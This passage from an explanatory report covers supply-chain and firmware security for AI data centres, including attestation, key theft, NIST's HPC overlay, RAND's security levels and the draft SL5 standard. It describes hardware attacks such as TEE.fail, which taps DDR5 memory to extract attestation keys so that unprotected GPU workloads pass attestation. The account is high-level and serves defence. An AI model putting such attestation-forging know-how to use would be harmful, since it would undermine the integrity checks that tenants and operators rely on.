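Outside review of firmware before release helps. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project set up OCP SAFE, a programme in which approved firms examine a maker's firmware and issue a signed endorsement that a verifier can check. CHIPS Alliance lists Caliptra's design and firmware as audited under the programme, but the 34 bugs were still found.

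Attestation is also limited by timing, because measured boot records only what a component loaded at startup. If an attacker later breaks into the running firmware through a flaw like the one in MegaRAC, without changing what is stored, the measurements stay the same. An implant that survives a restart has to be in storage, where measurement can find it if the chain of measurements extends that far. On the Supermicro board where Binarly altered the kernel, the startup checks ended at the bootloader, and measurements that stopped there would have missed the change.

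### When the reference value is missing or wrong

A verifier can compare a hash only with one that somebody has published. For a server with a dozen kinds of firmware from ten suppliers, the operator needs current values from all ten, for every version still in use. According to an IETF wiki, NVIDIA's public service has files for the company's own GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network card firmware and switch firmware. Values for a Broadcom switch chip or a Delta power supply have to come from somewhere else, and if they don't exist, a signed measurement of that part is of no use.

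Even NVIDIA's own reference values have failed to match genuine hardware. Its Hopper GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel and keep working. This repair changes the GPU's measurements, which older drivers did not recognise, so repaired GPUs failed attestation. NVIDIA told customers that such a failure was not a vulnerability and that drivers from r550.127.05 onwards accept the repaired hardware. An operator who saw the failure before reading the notice could not have told it apart from tampering.

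False alarms add up in large systems. If each of the 108 GPUs and CPUs in a Vera Rubin rack produced a false alarm in one check out of a thousand, about 10% of checks on the whole rack would fail when nothing was wrong (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁸). Staff who saw this every week would be tempted to let failed racks through.

### Stolen and forged keys

An attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. Caliptra's specification assumes that somebody might copy a chip's factory secret before the chip reaches its owner, for example at the plant that programs it. The thief could then derive the factory key and produce valid-looking reports for a chip running any firmware.

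An owner can defend against theft of the factory secret by adding random numbers to the chip on delivery. Caliptra mixes these into the owner's key, so a thief who has only the factory secret cannot compute that key. The owner records the new key and from then on rejects any other for that chip.

The method works only if the first registration happens over a connection that the thief can't intercept. At that point the owner has only the factory key to confirm that the new key is genuine, and the thief may have the factory key too. The chip has room for only two such random numbers, so a second-hand buyer may find both slots already used. If the chip is sent away for repair, somebody could copy the new secret as well.

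Software flaws can expose keys too. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* covers CVE-2026-6726, a flaw in shared TPM code that lets an attacker with high privileges on the machine falsify the keys the TPM uses for attestation. AMD rates its severity at 8.3 and lists its EPYC 4004 server processors among the affected products. AMD gave the fix to server makers and told owners to ask them for it, so the fix has to reach owners through the same chain as AMI's did.

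### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing creates a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix, explains that a TEE is meant to keep a tenant's data private and intact even when somebody else controls the machine. The paper presents an attack that extracts attestation keys by watching a server's memory.

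Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt the data they send to memory. The encryption is deterministic, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the same value stored at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. If 7 is encrypted as 31, an observer who has seen the processor store a known 7 will recognise it whenever 31 appears at that address again. With enough known values, the observer can build a dictionary and use it to work out a secret key by watching the processor use that key, without breaking the cipher.

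TEE.fail requires an attacker to open the server, place a circuit board between a memory module and its socket, and control the software on the host. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks from a few weeks earlier, worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the newest servers use, and the researchers took keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date.

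A forged report for a virtual machine also undermines the GPU's report because, as SecurityWeek explains, NVIDIA's scheme relies on a confidential virtual machine on the processor. The researchers ran GPU workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

In response to the research, Intel (2025) said it still considered physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD also published an advisory, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix.

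The reply is consistent with what the chips were designed to resist, and few criminals can open a server in a guarded data centre. But it is less reassuring to a tenant who bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust the provider, because the provider's staff have the access the attack needs. The attacker does not need the tenant's server either, since a dishonest provider could extract a key from one of its own genuine machines and use it to sign reports for unprotected ones. A verifier can make this harder by accepting reports only from a list of known machines, and makers can revoke a key once they learn it was stolen.

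The attack applies to keys that pass through the server's main memory. Caliptra holds its keys in a store inside the chip that software cannot read, so tapping the memory modules should not reveal them. Its threat model includes attacks that measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage, but excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package.

### How much of an AI rack can prove its firmware

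The chips that handle a model's weights have the best attestation coverage, while coverage of other equipment varies. NVIDIA states that confidential computing extends across the whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported that cloud providers were adopting it.

| Part | Means of attestation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
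| GPUs | Signed reports, with public reference values | An open design for the root of trust |
| CPUs | Measured boot, and reports for confidential virtual machines | A defence against memory tapping on current Intel and AMD chips |
| NVLink 6 switches, ConnectX-7 to ConnectX-9 network cards | SPDM reports, with reference values from NVIDIA | Little, if the operator collects the reports |
| BlueField DPUs | SPDM reports for BlueField-3 | BlueField-4, which Vera Rubin uses, is not on NVIDIA's March 2026 list |
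| BMC | Depends on the chip and the server maker | Common reference values across brands |
| Drives | Some models sign reports, as Seagate's did for NIST | Consistent support among makers |
| Power supplies, retimers, optical transceivers | Seldom any | Keys in the parts, and values to compare |

The March list comes from the latest edition of the network document, dated 4 March (NVIDIA, 2026), so support for BlueField-4 may follow. Caliptra's designers have extended their plans to BMCs, memory modules and power supplies, but those plans do not help with parts already installed in racks.

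Combining the reports is a separate problem. An NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026 described the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. Even if every chip in a rack passes, the rack may be wired to a chip outside it, so the verifier also has to check which parts are connected.

A server that supports attestation may not be using it. Attestation is off by default in NICo, NVIDIA's software for bare-metal providers, and neither NVIDIA nor Microsoft says what share of servers have their reports checked. A tenant can find out for one server by requesting a GPU report with a nonce the tenant chose. Most tenants can't check the BMC themselves and can only ask which firmware the provider measures, where the expected values come from and what happens to a server that fails.

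## Security requirements for AI data centres: the NIST overlay and the SL5 standard

Operators choose their own defences, such as separate management networks and attestation, and outsiders have little to compare those choices with. Two documents published in 2026 set out requirements for large computing facilities, though neither binds private companies. NIST wrote one for supercomputers of every kind, including those that train AI models. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wrote the other for AI companies that expect the most capable spy agencies to try to steal or sabotage their models.

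The NIST overlay and the SL5 standard both build on SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of hundreds of security controls. A control is a general requirement, such as checking the integrity of firmware. An overlay adapts a selection of controls to one kind of system by adding guidance.

### NIST's overlay for supercomputers

NIST's overlay, SP 800-234, adapts 60 controls from the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, the selection for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic damage (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). Most of the people who wrote it work for organisations that run high-performance computers, including US national laboratories, NASA and universities, and the group wanted rules that would not slow the machines down.

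The public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) divides a supercomputer into four zones for user login, management, computing and storage. It is strictest about the management zone. Only administrators may enter that zone, through an approved gateway, and their route must not overlap with the users' routes. If an operator can't log everything, logging the management zone takes priority.

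Unlike the controllers in Lava's survey, a BMC behind such a gateway would not respond to unknown hosts on the internet. But the rule covers only network paths, and a tenant with full control of a bare-metal server can reach the BMC through the motherboard. Guo and colleagues noted that a system shared by several tenants may need its own overlay.

The draft adds little on firmware. The baseline already requires operators to check the integrity of software and firmware, and the new guidance adds only an exemption for programs that users install themselves. To save time, the draft lets operators scan just one of several identical machines for known flaws. This works for flaws that all the machines share, but it would miss an implant in an unscanned machine. Guo and colleagues also accept that patches may have to wait for suppliers' schedules and for long computing jobs to finish.

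The draft keeps the baseline's 12 supply-chain controls, which include assessing suppliers and inspecting parts for tampering, but adds no guidance specific to supercomputers. For example, it does not explain how to check BMC firmware that came from a supplier's supplier.

### RAND's five security levels

The SL5 standard takes its name from a scale in which the research organisation RAND (2024) grades the protection of model weights by the attacker it should withstand. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated how likely each type of attacker was to succeed with each method. For example, it estimated that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state has more than an 80% chance.

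| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of supply-chain measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check the reputation of software before using it |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep a software inventory, and hold suppliers to the organisation's own standard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Audit the source code of hardware |
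| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Some of the measures were not yet feasible in 2024 |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL3, RAND already recommends that the organisation monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

The scale covers only the theft of weights, not sabotage, so a company could reach a high level and still be poorly protected against a supplier who corrupts a training run or shuts down a cluster. RAND described its lists as guidance, not a compliance regime, and warned that overly detailed rules can distract an organisation from its particular risks.

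RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, adapts 262 controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue. An organisation should be able to introduce these controls within six to 12 months.

### What the SL5 standard requires

The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), published in March, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The listed contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

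By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months, though it does not expect them to work at that level now. The first draft therefore mainly covers what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Unlike RAND's scale, it aims to protect models from sabotage as well as theft.

The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines in a single building that run only signed, tested code and have no connection to outside networks. Hardware would also limit how much data can leave. The draft doesn't set the limit, but at 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder using the entire allowance would need about 230 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights. This defence helps against supply-chain attacks because it works even if nobody finds the compromised part, as long as the device enforcing the limit is sound.

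The draft's supply-chain controls cover suppliers and parts:

- The operator keeps an inventory of its direct suppliers, ranked by how critical they are, and assesses them continuously. Its contracts pass the same requirements down to subcontractors.
- It inspects critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.
- It buys from more than one supplier where the market allows. Each network link between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.
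- It develops a component itself, or has one made, when the risk of buying it is unacceptable.

Most of these controls are a sentence or two referring the reader to NIST's general supply-chain guidance, SP 800-161. Thiergart and colleagues go into much more detail about accelerators, which they want to be secure even if the host is not. The chip must prevent the host from reading its protected memory, accept only firmware signed by its maker, encrypt its links to other chips and prove its identity through attestation. An intruder who took over the BMC, and through it the host, could then stop the server but not read the weights.

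The draft has no requirement specific to BMC firmware. For startup checks on parts other than accelerators, it relies on existing government frameworks.

Current accelerators do not meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a protected environment on the server's processor, and that chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. TEE.fail exploited both weaknesses. Because the required features have to be in a chip's design before it goes to the factory, the draft tells operators to write them into purchase contracts early. Early notice also helps chip makers. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes suppliers who learned of a security requirement only when a customer or an auditor tested the finished chip, when a fix was expensive or impossible.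 Designers can consult S.O.L.I.D., a set of requirements from the Open Compute Project, before they start.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who alters a chip at the factory could bypass every other protection, even if the chip is well designed. They propose that chip makers use anti-tamper techniques during design and manufacture, but a buyer can hardly check whether this was done.

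### How many accelerators to test

Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the operator must test a sample of them. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft does not specify the sample size, and the right size depends on the kind of problem the operator is looking for.

A design flaw is present in every chip of the same model, so testing one chip is enough if the test is good. But a good test is hard to devise. Supermicro's faulty signature check would probably have passed a simple test, because it rejected firmware images with no valid signature. It failed only when Binarly rearranged a genuine image so that the signature still matched. An operator would therefore do better to pay experts to attack a few chips for months than to run simple tests on hundreds.

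Tampering with individual chips is a different problem. If a fraction p of the chips is altered, a chip picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − p. A random sample of n chips misses all the altered ones with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of transceivers are altered, the chance of opening 100 and finding none altered is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 300 it is about 5%, so opening 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

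An attacker who wants access to one company's weights may need to alter only a few chips. If 5 chips in a delivery of 10,000 are altered, the altered share p is 0.05%.

| Altered chips in a delivery of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 100 misses them all | Chance that a sample of 300 misses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 37% | 5% |
| 5 (0.05%) | 95% | 86% |

The operator would have to test about 4,500 chips, nearly half the delivery, to have a 95% chance of finding one of the five. That figure comes from an exact count; the formula would give about 6,000 because it ignores that the number of untested chips shrinks with each test. If 300 chips pass, the operator can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are altered, but there could still be dozens of altered chips in this delivery.

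These figures also assume that the test always recognises an altered chip. If it does so only half the time, p is in effect halved, and a sample of 300 misses an alteration present in 1% of chips 22% of the time instead of 5%. The operator, not the supplier, has to pick the sample, at random and after delivery, because a supplier who chose the test units could send good ones.

Attestation fills part of the gap because software can check every chip at each startup, with little overhead. This would expose altered firmware on even a single chip, provided the chip's root of trust is intact. Altered circuits could escape both sampling and attestation, which is a good reason to limit outgoing data as well.

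### What AI companies say and what outsiders can check

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither fully meets SL3.

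Anthropic's own account is consistent with this. In a risk report published in August, the company acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers, and said that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The admission about its own security is good evidence because it goes against the company's interest, but the claim about other developers is harder to assess because Anthropic can't inspect them. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it protects its models with several layers of security, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), but that description would fit a company at almost any of RAND's levels.

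Cloud providers and their suppliers publish more technical detail. Microsoft describes a BMC chip that measures its own firmware, and NVIDIA documents how its NICo software cleans a server between tenants. But these documents describe designs, so a customer can't use them to check whether a particular server has the feature switched on.

Outsiders can check a few things. A tenant can request a signed report from a rented GPU. Researchers can scan the internet for exposed management interfaces, as Lava and Moore did, and a buyer can ask a supplier for the signed result of an OCP SAFE firmware review. Nobody outside the company can see who has access to the weights, whether the BMCs are isolated from one another, or how many chips the company tested on delivery.

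The SL5 standard would do little to change this. Under the current draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has backed giving independent evaluators access to AI companies' internal systems to assess their models and safeguards. If that access extended to firmware records and purchasing tests, evaluators could check most of the supply-chain controls.

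### A data centre that rival states would both trust

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face a harder version of the same problem, because each would have to check a rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how states could confirm that nobody is secretly running a large training job. In one method, each state declares how its chips have been used, and inspectors rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matches.

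The rerun requires the state's code and data, which the state will not hand to a rival. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest doing it in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak the information. They call this "a tall order" and include it among the mechanisms that take years to develop and so need an early start.

A hidden flaw in such a facility's chips could leak one state's secrets to the other, or falsify a result so that a dishonest declaration appears to match. Excluding suppliers by country does not help, because the chips the United States trusts most are the ones China has most reason to suspect, and vice versa.

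The two states could run each job on two sets of chips, one chosen by each side, and compare the results. This would expose a chip that falsified its results, although even accurate results would match only approximately because different chips round numbers differently. Leaks would be more likely because secrets would pass through both sides' hardware, so the building would have to release nothing but a yes or no for each job. Both sides could also take apart random chips from each delivery, but a few altered chips would probably go undetected, as they would in an ordinary purchase.

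Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about agreements that require less of the hardware. They argue that physical inspections, such as counting chips and installing cameras, can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. Interest in that technology has since grown. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues urged the United States to speed up work on verification tools for parties that distrust each other, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

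### SL5 now or basic measures first

The case for SL5 is that a thief who steals a leading model avoids billions of dollars in training costs and can remove its safeguards, and that SL3, by definition, does not stop a determined state. Thiergart and colleagues expect the stakes to rise as models take over AI research, since a stolen model could then help its new owner build better ones.

Supporters also point to lead times. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who directed the RAND work, proposes a national programme to reach SL5. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the AI companies could do much more and should be required to.

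The main objection to SL5 is that it would slow the companies down. Rosen, who wants better security, told the newspaper that isolating systems and restricting staff access could delay the development of new models. If only one company accepted the delay, it could fall behind its competitors. The draft standard also rules out direct network links between enclaves in different buildings, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft does not estimate what these restrictions would cost.

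A private company may also be unable to meet some SL5 requirements. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models and says that operators could build them today with proven technology. Their fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for general use, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects.

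Others would start with basic security measures, and recent attacks support that view. Stealing LiteLLM's publishing token did not take a state's resources, and neither would guessing the factory passwords on a GPU provider's servers. A state can use these routes too, and has no reason to plant a chip in a server it can enter with a password. If the reported assessments are right, the two companies have not finished the SL3 measures, which RAND thinks an organisation can introduce within a year.

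The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the measures need different resources. Changing passwords, isolating BMCs and separating build steps mostly take the time of a company's existing security staff, and they should come first. Ordering chips with better memory protection or choosing a site for a shielded building takes negotiation and money, and delay does more harm there. Better memory protection can't be added to an accelerator after it leaves the factory, so a company that wants the option of SL5 in 2029 has to negotiate with chip makers while it is still working on SL3. Full SL5 operation is harder to justify today, because its heaviest burden falls on daily research and the draft lists as an open question whether some of its protections can work at all.
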